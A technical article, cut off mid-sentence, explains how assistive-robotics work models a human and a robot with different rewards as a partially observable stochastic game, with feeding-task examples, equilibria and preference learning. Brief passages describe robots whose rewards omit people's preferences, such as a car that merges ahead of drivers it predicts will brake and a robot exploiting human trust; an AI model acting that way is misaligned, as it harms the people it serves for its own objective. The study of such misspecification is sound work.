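# Reward misalignment between a human and a robot in two-agent Dec-POMDPs

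## Two agents, partial information and one shared reward

When a robot arm feeds a person who can move only their head, the arm carries the spoon and the person turns and tilts their head to meet it. Each has information that the other lacks. The standard mathematical model for this situation is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It describes several agents (anything that chooses actions, including people) who act on their own partial observations to maximise one shared reward, a number that measures how well things are going at each step. Researchers in assistive robotics, who build robots that help people eat, wash or dress, use the version with two agents. Qin, Ban and colleagues (2024) start from this version in *Learning Human-Aware Robot Policies for Adaptive Assistance*, but let the human's reward differ from the robot's.

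*Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019) simulates the physics of the feeding task. A robot holds a spoon loaded with small spheres that stand for food, and has to get them into the mouth of a person in a wheelchair without spilling. Ten times a second, the robot picks a change of angle for each of the seven joints in its arm. In versions where the person takes part, they pick four numbers that move their head. Each run of the task, called an episode, lasts 200 steps, or 20 seconds. *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds several *Assistive Gym* tasks in a much faster simulator and cuts the person's part in feeding to two numbers, one for turning the head and one for nodding it.

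### From one agent to two

Suppose first that the person holds still and the robot has complete information. The problem is then a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T and a reward function r. A state fully describes one moment, including the angle and speed of every joint, the position of the spoon and of each piece of food, and the direction the head faces. The transition function gives the probability T(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and r(s, a) is the reward for taking that action there. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The robot therefore needs no memory, and a rule that maps each state and the time left to an action can be optimal.

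A real robot does not receive the state. Assistive Gym gives each simulated person one of three physical limitations at random (a tremor, weak joints or a reduced range of motion), and the robot does not observe which. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models this by adding a set of observations and a function that gives the probability of each observation. Past observations now matter, as the tremor shows. The simulator produces it by adding an offset of up to 20 degrees to the angle at which the person is trying to hold their head, and flipping the sign of the offset at every step. A robot without memory has only the latest reading of the head's angle, which mixes the intended position with the offset. If the person keeps aiming for the same position, the average of two consecutive readings is that position, so a robot with memory can hold the spoon there.

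A POMDP treats the person as part of the environment, so a head movement is modeled like any other physical event. This is adequate when the person holds a pose but poor when they help with the task. Erickson and colleagues trained robots with a motionless person, then again with a person whose movements were chosen by a second learned policy. With the moving person, the best robot's success rate in feeding rose from 88% to 99%, measured over 100 trials, and the average gain across the five tasks run both ways was about 30 percentage points. Average reward in feeding rose for three of the four robots and stayed flat for the fourth.

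The model has to treat the robot and the person as separate decision-makers, which is what "decentralised" means in its name. A single controller that chose both the arm's and the head's movements would need to receive everything both agents observe and to control the person's head, and no robot can do either.

### The elements of the model in the feeding task

Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives the full definition for any number of agents. For a human H and a robot R it comes to the following list, usually written as a tuple:

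⟨{H, R}, S, b_0, A_H, A_R, T, r, O_H, O_R, Z, N, γ⟩

| Element | What it is | In the feeding task |
|---|---|---|
| {H, R} | the agents | the person and the robot |
| S | the states | joints of arm and head, spoon, food, the person's physical limitation |
| b_0 | the probabilities of the starting states | random head orientation, random limitation, arm shifted by up to 5 cm along each axis |
| A_H, A_R | each agent's actions | four changes of head angle; seven changes of arm-joint angle |
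| T | the probability of the next state, given the state and both actions | the physics of arm, head and food |
| r | one reward per step, given the state and both actions | higher as the spoon nears the mouth and when food enters it |
| O_H, O_R | each agent's possible observations | what the person senses; what the robot's sensors deliver |
| Z | the probability of each pair of observations, given both actions and the state they lead to | how sensors and senses respond to the situation |
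| N | the horizon, the number of steps in an episode | 200 |
| γ | the discount factor, between 0 and 1 | can be 1, because the episode ends |

Qin and colleagues write a shorter tuple, (S, O, A, T, r), where O is the pair of observation sets and A is the pair of action sets. They leave the other elements implicit.

The two observation rows set this model apart from a POMDP. In feeding, the robot observes its own joint angles, the position and orientation of its hand, the forces on that hand, and the position and orientation of the person's head. *Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks* (He, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) also specifies the human's observations, for a robot that scratches an itch. The person senses their own joint angles and sees where the robot's hand is. Applied to feeding, this means the person has no access to the arm's force readings,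 and the robot cannot sense the strain in the person's neck.

Neither agent's observations include the reward. The reward is used to compare policies during computation or training, and it need not be available afterwards. In the set-up of He et al., for example, the robot gets a reward signal while it trains with simulated people but none when it meets a new person.

### Policies, histories and return

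A policy maps an agent's local history to its next action. The local history is the list of the agent's own observations and actions so far. If h_R^t is the robot's local history at step t, its policy π_R gives the action a_R^t = π_R(h_R^t), and the person's policy π_H works the same way on h_H^t. A policy may instead give a probability for each action. The two policies together form a joint policy. They may have been designed together, but during the meal each takes only its own agent's history as input.

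One episode leaves a trajectory, which Qin and colleagues write as ξ: the sequence of states, observations and actions from the first step to the last. The return is the sum of the rewards along it. Because transitions and observations involve chance, one compares joint policies by their expected return,

J(π_H, π_R) = E[ r(s^0, a^0) + r(s^1, a^1) + … + r(s^(N−1), a^(N−1)) ],

where a^t is the pair of actions at step t. With a discount factor below 1, the reward at step t counts γ^t times as much, so that early rewards weigh more. Models without a fixed end need this to keep the sum finite. A meal of 200 steps does not.

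In practice, researchers often drop the history. Qin and colleagues define their policies on the current observation alone, and Amato warns that such policies can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory. One would expect a loss in the case of the tremor. Yet when Hinckeldey and colleagues trained both kinds on their five tasks, networks that carry a memory from step to step did no better than networks without one, and they did clearly worse with one of the training methods. The observations in these tasks include joint speeds as well as angles, and the speeds probably provide some of the information that a history would.

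### One reward for the team

The standard Dec-POMDP has one reward function, which the human and the robot share, so J above is the return of both. If the states, actions and observations stay the same but each agent may have its own reward function, r_H for the human and r_R for the robot, the model is a partially observable stochastic game (POSG). Amato describes the Dec-POMDP as the subclass of POSGs in which all agents have the same reward.

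When the agents share one reward, every joint policy has a single expected return, and a solution is a joint policy that maximizes it. If the human and the robot have different rewards, each joint policy has two expected returns, J_H for the human and J_R for the robot, and a joint policy that maximizes J_H may not maximize J_R. There may then be no joint policy that is best for both agents, so we have to ask what each agent would do given what the other does.

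### Best responses and equilibria

The robot's policy π_R is a best response to the person's policy π_H if no other policy would give the robot a higher return against it:

J_R(π_H, π_R) ≥ J_R(π_H, π_R′) for every alternative π_R′.

The definition for the person is the same with the roles exchanged. A pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the other, so neither agent can gain by changing its policy alone.

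A simplified meal shows how this works even with a shared reward. The robot can bring the spoon from the front or the side, and the person can face forward or turn to the side. They choose at the same time, and the numbers are the return they both receive.

| | Person faces forward | Person turns to the side |
|---|---|---|
| Spoon comes from the front | 10 | 0 |
| Spoon comes from the side | 0 | 6 |

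If the person faces forward, the robot's best response is to come from the front, and the person's best response to that is to face forward, so the policies that earn 10 are a Nash equilibrium. The policies that earn 6 are also an equilibrium. If the person always turns to the side, a robot that switches to the front alone reduces the team's return from 6 to 0, as does a person who switches alone. (In a third equilibrium, both choose at random, the robot picking front and the person picking forward with probability 3/8 each, for an expected return of 3.75.) With a shared reward, the best joint policy is always a Nash equilibrium, because if one agent could gain by switching alone, the team would gain too, and the policy would not have been the best. But a Nash equilibrium need not be the best joint policy, and two agents who improve their policies one at a time can settle on the equilibrium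 that earns 6 and stay there.

A similar pattern appears in simulation. Hinckeldey and colleagues took 32 separately trained robot–person teams per task and paired every robot with every simulated person. Some of the strategies were incompatible. In one task, they point to a team whose members did well together but failed when paired with outsiders. Nobody has shown that these policies are exact equilibria, but the pattern matches the table's result for a robot that learned to come from the front and a person who learned to turn to the side.

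### Why researchers train policies instead of computing them

Checking every joint policy to avoid the lesser equilibria is feasible only for very small problems. If each agent has just two actions and two possible observations, a horizon of 3 gives it 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 possible observation histories. A policy fixes an action for each history, so there are 2^7 = 128 policies per agent and 16,384 joint policies. With a horizon of 5, each agent has 31 histories and about two billion policies, and there are more than 10^18 joint policies. The feeding task has 200 steps and continuous observations, so its joint policies cannot be enumerated.

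There are better methods than enumeration, but there is a proven limit to what they can do. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002), Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved that deciding whether a finite Dec-POMDP has a joint policy with at least a given expected return is NEXP-complete, even with two agents and a horizon shorter than the number of states. This makes it one of the hardest problems in NEXP, the class of problems that a computer could solve in exponential time if it could always guess correctly. NEXP is known to be larger than P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP. If NEXP is also larger than the class of problems solvable in exponential time, as most complexity theorists believe, the worst cases take more than exponential time. The same question is P-complete for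 an MDP and PSPACE-complete for a POMDP, so a POMDP needs only polynomial memory, though probably more than polynomial time. For an infinite horizon, no algorithm can answer the question for every Dec-POMDP, as the shorter conference version by Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman points out.

The proof shows why the problem is hard by turning a puzzle about tiling a huge board into a task for two agents. The environment picks two squares at random and reveals one to each agent, and each agent names a tile for its square. The team avoids a penalty only if the two answers obey the rules about which tiles may touch. Neither agent learns the other's square, so they can be sure of success only if both answer from one complete, valid tiling that they agreed on in advance. Deciding whether such a tiling exists is NEXP-complete. A robot and a person at a meal face a milder version of this problem.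 The robot's best action after a given history depends on what the person does after every history they might have had in the meantime, so a planner cannot work out the robot's policy one history at a time.

The theorem concerns exact solutions in the worst case. Particular problems may be much easier, but researchers cannot rely on solving a model the size of the feeding task exactly. They therefore use reinforcement learning, which improves policies by trial and error in simulation but does not guarantee finding the best pair. The usual method in this field is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts a neural-network policy in small, bounded steps towards actions that led to more reward than expected.

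Erickson and colleagues ran PPO for 10 million time steps, or 50,000 episodes, for each robot and task. For the case where the person helps, they trained one network for the robot and one for the human at the same time on the same reward, a procedure known as co-optimisation. Qin and colleagues also updated both policies with PPO, but each on its own reward.

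## Giving the human and the robot different rewards

A robot can get all the food into someone's mouth and still feed them badly, for instance by pressing the spoon too hard against their lips. Researchers in assistive robotics have modeled this concern in three ways. Assistive Gym adds the person's preferences to the reward that both agents share. He et al. also use a shared reward but hide some of its parameters from the robot. Qin et al. include the preferences only in the human's reward, so the two agents have different rewards.

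### Preferences in the shared reward

At every step, Assistive Gym computes a task reward, r_task, and a preference reward, r_pref. The preference reward is never positive. It subtracts points for things that people tend to dislike when a robot handles them. Erickson and colleagues trained the robot on the sum of the two, and they trained the person on the same sum in the versions where the person moves. They define the preference reward as a weighted sum of seven costs:

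r_pref = −(α_1 ω_1 C_1 + α_2 ω_2 C_2 + … + α_7 ω_7 C_7)

Each C is a cost computed from the current state, each ω is its weight, and each α is 1 for tasks where the cost applies and 0 otherwise.

| Cost | Default weight |
|---|---|
| High speed of the robot's hand | 0.25 |
| Force on the body away from the target (in feeding, the mouth) | 0.01 |
| Force above 10 newtons near the target | 0.05 |
| Food or water spilled on the person | 1 |
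| Food or water entering the mouth at high speed | 1 |
| Force from clothing on the body | 0.01 |
| High pressure from large tools | 0.01 |

The costs measure different things, such as speed, force and spilled food, so their weights do not show which ones people mind most. Pressure is a separate cost because some tasks, such as lifting a person's arm, need a large force, which is acceptable if it is spread over a wide area.

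That task also shows that a robot may fail to meet preferences even when its reward includes them. The trained robots often lifted the arm with the thin edge of the tool, which put high pressure on the skin and incurred a large penalty. The best robot succeeded in only 8% of trials. Its reward was complete, but the training method had not found a policy that did well on it, which is a different problem from reward misalignment.

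The default weights are the same for every simulated person, so the robots learn a single way of treating everyone.

### A shared reward with hidden parameters

People who need help differ from one another, and the robot usually doesn't know in advance how they differ. He et al. model this with a two-agent Dec-POMDP in which the human and the robot share a reward function R(s, a_R, a_H), but the robot does not observe the part of the state that contains R's parameters. In their scratching task, the hidden parameter is where the person's arm itches.

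Both agents still have the same reward, so the model remains a Dec-POMDP. If the itch is near the elbow, both earn reward when the robot scratches there. The robot doesn't know where the itch is, but it has a reason to find out because its own return depends on it.

The itch is part of the task itself, but the same construction works for preferences about how to do the task. The preference weights w are added to the state, and only the human observes them. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) hides information from both agents. A human and a robot take turns building a structure, and each has a picture of how it should look from one side. Both pictures are in the state, but each agent observes only its own. The two agents share a single team objective.

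### Splitting the reward

In December 2024, Qin and colleagues took the preferences out of the robot's reward. They define the rewards on a whole trajectory ξ:

r_task = φ_task(ξ)

r_pref = φ_pref(ξ; w)

r_H(ξ) = r_task + r_pref

r_R(ξ) = r_task

The function φ_task measures how much of the task the pair completed and how well. The function φ_pref measures how satisfied the human is with how the task was done, and w contains the weights for that human. In the basic case, the human's reward includes both parts and the robot's includes only the task part, so the two rewards differ by exactly r_pref. The method Qin and colleagues propose adds an estimate of r_pref to the robot's reward.

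This paper and the one on Assistive Gym define r_H differently. Erickson and colleagues, in the Assistive Gym paper, use r_H for the preference part alone and r for the sum that both agents maximize. Qin and colleagues use r_H for the sum. Both papers use r_R for the task reward, which is only part of what the robot maximizes in Assistive Gym but all of what it maximizes in the basic case of Qin and colleagues. From here on, r_H means the sum.

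The newer paper also has a small mismatch between its general model, which has a reward r(s, a) for each step, and the definitions above, which score whole trajectories. The two are compatible if a trajectory's score is a sum over steps, as with the amount of food spilled or the total excess force. A preference about the whole meal, such as for an even pace, would fit only if the state also recorded enough of the past.

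For their experiments, Qin and colleagues use three features based on Assistive Gym's costs: food particles that land outside the target, force applied away from the target, and excessive force, with a threshold typically set at 10 newtons. If n is the number of stray particles and F_off and F_high are the totals of the two kinds of force, the preference reward in the style of Assistive Gym is

r_pref = −(w_spill · n + w_off · F_off + w_high · F_high).

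Of the five sets of weights listed, Setting 0 matches Assistive Gym's defaults, and the other four represent simulated users with different priorities.

| Setting | w_spill | w_high | w_off | Kind of user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | Assistive Gym's defaults |
| 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.01 | dislikes spills and excessive force |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.1 | dislikes force above all |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.001 | has few demands |
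| 4 | 10 | 0.005 | 0.1 | dislikes spills, cares little about force |

The task reward counts fully for every user, so each weight determines how much task reward a user would give up to satisfy a preference. A user with setting 1 would give up 10 points to avoid one spilled particle, and a user with setting 3 would give up a tenth of a point. The weight on off-target force is ten times as high in setting 4 as in setting 1, although Qin and colleagues describe the user with setting 4 as insensitive to force.

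All five users want less spilling and less force, and differ only in how much they would give up to get them. A robot that could avoid both without doing the task worse would suit all of them, whichever one it was feeding. Real people can also want opposite things. In Assistax, Hinckeldey and colleagues give each simulated person a preferred range of contact force and a preferred range of speed, with full reward inside each range and less outside it. A force of 4.5 newtons earns about 14% of the full force reward under the default range of 1.5 to 3.5 newtons, but all of it if the person's range extends to 5 newtons.

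### Why the model is a partially observable stochastic game

Qin and colleagues call their model a Dec-POMDP and list a single reward r in its tuple, but they then define two rewards, r_H = r_task + r_pref for the human and r_R = r_task for the robot. A Dec-POMDP requires all agents to have the same reward, written R^1 = R^2 = … = R^N in *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The two rewards are equal only if r_pref is zero on every trajectory, but for each of the five users above, a single spilled particle makes it negative. The model is therefore strictly a POSG. Replacing r in the tuple with the pair r_H and r_R would correct this, and nothing else would need to change.

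Calling the problem a POSG does not change the experiments, because training each policy on its own reward is normal in a POSG. But several facts about Dec-POMDPs no longer hold, and the idea of a best joint policy for the team no longer applies. We can still ask which joint policy is best for the person, which is arguably the right question in assistive robotics. But that policy need not be a Nash equilibrium, because the robot might get a higher return by deviating from it.

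Exact algorithms also achieve less when the rewards differ. *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein, 2004) describes an algorithm that finds an optimal solution when the agents share payoffs. In a general POSG, according to another version of the paper (Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues), the algorithm eliminates dominated strategies. An agent can replace a dominated strategy with another policy, or a random mixture of policies, without ever doing worse, whatever the other agent does. Many policies may remain, and the algorithm does not choose among them.

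Training by trial and error also becomes less predictable. When the rewards differ, a change that raises the robot's reward can lower the person's. The person then adjusts, and the two can keep adjusting to each other without settling.

Even a complete list of equilibria would not be enough to predict what a real person will do. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) starts from a general game in which the human and the robot have separate reward functions, and gives three reasons not to assume that people solve it. The computation is intractable. When the rewards differ, the game has many equilibria, and the robot cannot tell which one the person has in mind. People also do not make everyday decisions this way. Dragan's research group therefore used simpler models of the person. In one, the person treats the robot's plan as fixed and chooses the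 best response to it.

Although the model is now a POSG, the two agents are not opponents. Both are rewarded equally when the food reaches the person being fed, and their interests conflict only where gaining speed or some other part of the task reward reduces the person's comfort. If the robot's estimate of r_pref were exactly right, r_R would equal r_H and the model would be a Dec-POMDP again.

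The preprint places the misalignment in the reward functions, but the abstract of the journal version (Qin and colleagues, 2025) places it in "human and robot observations". If the agents differed only in what they observe, they could share one reward, and the Dec-POMDP label would be correct, as it is in He and colleagues' work.

### The same idea with full observation

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) had already defined a similar model for cooperative games, the hidden-utility Markov game, in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*. The game is a tuple ⟨S, A, P, R_w, R_t⟩, where P is the transition function, R_t is the task reward and R_w is a hidden reward that only the partner can see. The assistant, with policy π_a, maximizes R_t, while the partner, who stands for the human and has policy π_w, maximizes R_w. Both players observe the full state, so the assistant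 lacks only the hidden reward.

A solution is a Nash equilibrium. If J(π_a, π_w | R) is the expected return under reward R, the pair (π_a*, π_w*) has to meet two conditions:

J(π_a*, π_w* | R_w) ≥ J(π_a*, π_w′ | R_w) for every alternative π_w′

J(π_a*, π_w* | R_t) ≥ J(π_a′, π_w* | R_t) for every alternative π_a′

The first condition measures the partner's gains in hidden reward, and the second measures the assistant's gains in task reward. The paper prints π_w′ on the right of the second condition, but the definition of an equilibrium requires π_w*. Setting R_t = r_R and R_w = r_H gives the equilibrium conditions for the feeding model, except that the policies in a POSG take observation histories as input instead of the state.

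Yu and colleagues test their approach in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve soup. They restrict the hidden reward R_w to a weighted sum of game events, such as picking up an onion or delivering a dish, so it has the same linear form as the preference reward in feeding. But Qin and colleagues add r_pref to the task reward, while R_w replaces the partner's task reward. A partner in Overcooked may therefore not care about the official score.

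In one kitchen, onion soup is the efficient choice, but a human player may dislike onions and fetch only tomatoes. An assistant trained with partners who all maximized the official score added onions to the tomatoes and made soup worth nothing. The assistant failed even on its own reward, R_t, because it did not identify its partner's goal.

Yu and colleagues also prove that for every policy the partner might follow, some hidden reward makes that policy part of an equilibrium. In this sense, the model covers any partner whose policy stays fixed. However, a hidden reward of zero everywhere always satisfies this result, because it makes every policy a best response for the partner. So finding a reward that fits a person's behaviour is not evidence that the person has the preferences it describes.

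Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2025) adopt the definition in *CooT* to train an assistant that adjusts to new partners. They also apply it to a simulated football attack in which the assistant plays with two teammates, each with their own hidden preferences.

### Having the reward and having the information

When researchers write that a robot "lacks" a person's preferences, they may mean that its reward leaves out those preferences or that the robot cannot observe them. Either can be true without the other.

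When Assistax's preference rewards are on, the human and the robot maximize the same reward, r_task + r_pref, and both observe seven extra numbers that give the preferred ranges and the weights. Assistive Gym is a special case in which the weights never change, so the robot doesn't have to infer them.

In He and colleagues' model, the robot's reward depends on what the person needs, which the robot cannot observe. Assistance games have the same structure. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes them as a collaboration in which the robot aims to help the human reach an objective that the robot is uncertain about.

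Qin and colleagues' basic case and the hidden-utility Markov game both have both gaps. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) gives a more general version, in which the robot and the human each have a reward function and know only their own. Depending on these functions, the agents may collaborate, compete or do some of both.

That leaves the robot that knows what the person wants but gets no reward for providing it. The clearest examples come from driving. Dragan describes an autonomous car that has a model of a human driver's reward, learned in advance from behaviour. For each plan, the car computes how the driver would respond, and it then chooses the plan whose outcome is best for the car:

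u_H*(u_R) = the human actions that maximize R_H, given the robot's plan u_R

u_R* = the robot plan that maximizes R_R, given the response u_H*(u_R)

The human's reward appears only in the first line, where the car uses it to predict the driver. Such a car sometimes merges in front of a person because it predicts that they will brake. In a driving simulator, it earned significantly more of its own reward than a car that treated people as moving obstacles. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (2019) studies a similar situation, in which the robot knows both objectives and the human knows only one.

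A designer can correct this by changing the reward. In *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018), the car again has access to the human driver's costs, but its own cost function includes an extra term for the inconvenience it causes the driver.

| | The robot observes the preferences | The robot does not observe them |
|---|---|---|
| **Its reward includes them** | Assistive Gym (fixed weights); Assistax; *Courteous Autonomous Cars* | He and colleagues; assistance games |
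| **Its reward leaves them out** | the merging car that Dragan describes; *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* | Qin and colleagues, basic case; Yu and colleagues |

A robot whose reward includes the person's preferences can use any clue about them to serve the person better, while a robot whose reward leaves them out can use the same clue only to predict what the person will do. Better sensors or a few questions to the user may therefore be enough to help the person when the reward is right, but they are not guaranteed to help when it is wrong.

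### A worked example

Suppose the robot can deliver food in two ways. Fast delivery earns a task reward of 100 but spills one particle and applies six units of excess force. Gentle delivery takes a little longer, so it earns a task reward of 98, but it has no penalties. These outcomes are invented, but the weights come from Qin and colleagues. Neither delivery applies off-target force, so the weight on that force has no effect. Assume for now that the person meets the spoon the same way each time.

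A careful user with setting 1 has weights of 10 for a spill and 0.5 for excess force. This user's reward is 100 − 10 × 1 − 0.5 × 6 = 87 for fast delivery and 98 for gentle delivery. An undemanding user with setting 3 has weights of 0.1 and 0.005, so the rewards are 100 − 0.1 − 0.03 = 99.87 for fast delivery and 98 for gentle delivery. The robot's own reward is 100 for fast delivery and 98 for gentle delivery, so it chooses fast delivery for both users. The careful user loses 11 points as a result, and the undemanding user loses nothing. The robot's reward differs from the user's in both cases, but the difference does harm only when the user would have chosen differently.

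| Setting | Human's return, fast | Human's return, gentle | Loss if the robot is fast | Loss if the robot is gentle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (defaults) | 98.7 | 98 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 1 (careful) | 87 | 98 | 11 | 0 |
| 2 (dislikes force) | 69 | 98 | 29 | 0 |
| 3 (undemanding) | 99.87 | 98 | 0 | 1.87 |
| 4 (dislikes spills) | 89.97 | 98 | 8.03 | 0 |

With these numbers, a designer who knew nothing about individual users would do well to make the robot gentle with everyone, because the largest loss would then be 1.87 points instead of 29. This works only because gentle delivery lowers the task reward only slightly. If it earned a task reward of 80 instead of 98, the user who dislikes force would still prefer it, but the other four would be better off with fast delivery. No single policy would then suit everyone, so the robot would need to know which user it was feeding.

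So far the person has had no choice to make. Now the careful user can either lean in to meet the spoon or hold back. Holding back prevents the spill but slows the meal, so the task reward falls to 92 with fast delivery and 90 with gentle delivery. The excess force of fast delivery stays at six units. Each cell gives the robot's return, then the human's.

| | Person leans in | Person holds back |
|---|---|---|
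| Fast delivery | 100, 87 | 92, 89 |
| Gentle delivery | 98, 98 | 90, 90 |

If the two choose at the same time, the robot does better with fast delivery whether the person leans in (100 against 98) or holds back (92 against 90). The person's best response to fast delivery is to hold back, which gives them 89 instead of 87. Fast delivery to a person who holds back is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and it is worse for both than gentle delivery to a person who leans in. The robot gets 92 instead of 98, so leaving the person's preferences out of its reward has also reduced its task reward. If both agents had the human's reward, the only equilibrium would be gentle delivery with the person leaning in.

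The result changes if the person can see how fast the spoon is coming before deciding. The careful user will then hold back from a fast spoon and lean in to a gentle one. A robot that knows this user's reward can predict that reaction, as Dragan's car does, and will choose gentle delivery because it earns 98 rather than 92. The robot still has no reward for the person's comfort. It is gentle because this person's reaction to a fast spoon reduces the robot's reward.

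Many people who need a feeding robot cannot pull back. If the careful user is one of them, a robot rewarded only for the task will choose fast delivery even if it knows the user's preferences perfectly, and the user will still lose 11 points.

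## Why the robot does not know what the human prefers

Designers could remove the misalignment by giving the robot the human's reward, r_task + r_pref, but they would need to know which features belong in r_pref and how much weight the person being fed puts on each. There are seven obstacles to learning this, and collecting more data of the same kind removes only some of them.

### No sensor measures the weights

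A robot's force sensor can detect that a spoon is pressing on someone's lips with 12 newtons, but no instrument measures how much the person minds. In the model, the preference weights w appear in the human's reward but in none of the robot's observations O_R. Qin and colleagues call these preferences subjective and opaque to robots, and add that people often find them hard to articulate, so asking only partly solves the problem.

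The robot can still learn about w from its effect on what the person does. If P(w) is the robot's initial belief about the weights and h_R is its history of observations and actions, Bayes' rule gives

P(w | h_R) ∝ P(h_R | w) · P(w).

Each meal gives the robot evidence about w only if people with different weights behave differently, so that P(h_R | w) varies with w. If they all behave alike, P(h_R | w) is the same for all w, and the robot's belief does not change even after a thousand meals. This may be nearly true of people who cannot pull back from the spoon. A careful user and an undemanding user both sit still, so the robot cannot distinguish them unless it can also detect a wince or a complaint.

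Simulation makes the problem look easier than it is. He and colleagues train the robot with a reward signal that depends on the hidden information, so it can learn which movements go with which needs. A real person provides no such signal, so the robot can rely only on whatever associations the simulator contained.

### Designers leave things out

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract. An ideal contract would specify what each party owes in every circumstance, but economists have long accepted that people can rarely write one. Suppose a farmer promises to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither party means that the farmer must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas, but the agreement does not state these exceptions.

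They argue that reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons. The feeding examples below are invented.

| Why contracts have gaps | Why rewards have gaps | What this could look like in feeding |
|---|---|---|
| The parties cannot think of every circumstance | Neither can the designer | Nobody considers that the arm blocks the view of the television |
| Thinking and drafting take effort | So do design and engineering | The designer knows that jerky movements are unpleasant but writes no term for them |
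| A court could not observe or verify some facts | No known technique can teach the robot some rewards | Embarrassment at being fed in company |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | The designer plans to revise the reward | Comfort terms wait until after the first trials |
| The parties expect a court to fill the gap | The designer expects someone else to fill it | A therapist sets the force limit for each patient |

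Contract parties also leave gaps for strategic reasons, such as to avoid revealing private information. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find this harder to apply to reward design, since a designer does not bargain with a machine. However, designers do sometimes deliberately hide information from a learning system so that it performs better in a new setting. They conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

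In the model, this obstacle affects the function φ_pref itself. Qin and colleagues' version has three features, so the robot can estimate only three weights. If a person dislikes hot food and temperature is not a feature, no amount of data will let the robot estimate a weight for it. The robot may even wrongly conclude that someone who hesitates over steaming soup is worried about spills. Data can help indirectly if the three features fit a person's behaviour so badly that the designer looks for a fourth.

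Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept that a contractor has interests of their own while a robot has only the goal its designer gives it, but they think this difference matters less than it seems. Once the robot has trained on an incomplete reward, it and the person each act to do well on their own reward, as in the two-reward model. They also point out that human contracts work despite their gaps because culture and law supply the missing terms. For example, a new care assistant knows without being told that soup should not drip on a clean shirt. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on building AI that can fill gaps in the same way.

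### People differ, and so do situations

A designer who thought of every feature would still have to choose the weights. Qin and colleagues designed the five users in their experiments to differ. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) provide some data on real people. They asked 12 people, aged 22 to 65, how far a simulated robot arm carrying a utensil over a table should stay from a person, depending on how sharp the utensil is, and from the stove, depending on the heat.

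Six participants described the same general preference for the robot's distance from the person. The other six described five variants of it, one of them shared by two people. Seven participants agreed on the robot's distance from the stove, and the other five each had their own variant. One participant thought this distance was irrelevant when the stove was off, while another still wanted the robot to avoid the space directly above it.

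These counts are rough. A single reviewer sorted short written answers, grouping the general ones together and keeping the detailed ones separate unless their details matched. People who wrote more were therefore more likely to be counted as different, and two people who gave the same vague answer may have had different distances in mind. Still, the study shows that a single default would have missed what many participants described.

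More data helps here. Participants answered questions that each showed two scenes and asked in which one the robot better respected a given feature. They then rated how well the resulting models captured their preferences, on a scale from 4 to 28. The average rating was 12.3 for a model that used none of their answers, 19.4 with 25 answers per feature, 22.3 with 50 and 22.7 with 100. Most of the improvement came from the first 50 answers. At 50 answers per feature, Assistive Gym's seven costs would take 350 answers, which is a lot to ask of a user.

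Context can also make any fixed set of weights wrong. Qin and colleagues' spill penalty is w_spill times the number of stray particles, whether the food is scalding soup or cold rice. A person may mind spilling the soup far more than spilling the rice, and then no single value of w_spill fits both meals. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues keep the weights fixed and replace each feature φ_i(s) with a calibrated version φ′_i(φ_i(s), s), which also depends on the rest of the state. For instance, when the stove is off, every distance from it can map to the same value. They argue that the person's preference for safety stays the same, and the situation changes only how much a given distance matters for safety.

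### The same behaviour fits many rewards

Now suppose the features are right and the robot can watch the person indefinitely. In the earlier example, the person sees a fast spoon coming and can lean in or hold back. Leaning in gives a task reward of 100, one spilled particle and six units of excess force. Holding back gives a task reward of 92 and the same excess force, but no spill.

| Setting | Return from leaning in | Return from holding back | The person |
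|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (defaults) | 98.7 | 91.7 | leans in |
| 1 (careful) | 87 | 89 | holds back |
| 2 (dislikes force) | 69 | 62 | leans in |
| 3 (undemanding) | 99.87 | 91.97 | leans in |
| 4 (dislikes spills) | 89.97 | 91.97 | holds back |

The six units of force reduce the person's reward equally whether they lean in or hold back, so they cancel out. A person holds back exactly when w_spill is greater than 8, and the robot cannot learn anything about w_high from this choice. The user who dislikes force loses 29 points from fast delivery but reacts to the fast spoon just like the undemanding user, who loses nothing. All five users lean in to a gentle spoon, so that choice does not help the robot either. A different situation would help, such as one where the person can reduce the force by accepting a slower meal.

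Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, have long known about this kind of ambiguity. If an agent always acts optimally, observing it in enough different environments removes the ambiguity, except for differences that do not matter, such as whether every reward is doubled.

The ambiguity is wider if the reward can take any form. Some hidden reward fits any fixed policy, as mentioned earlier, and the proof of this result (Lemma 5.1) by Yu and colleagues shows how much freedom remains. They first let the assistant play its best response to the partner's policy π_w and treat the assistant as part of the environment. They then add a bonus for randomness to the partner's return, with strength α. Under this objective, a partner chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action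 a in state s and continuing with the policy. The policy therefore determines how much worse each action is than the most likely action a*:

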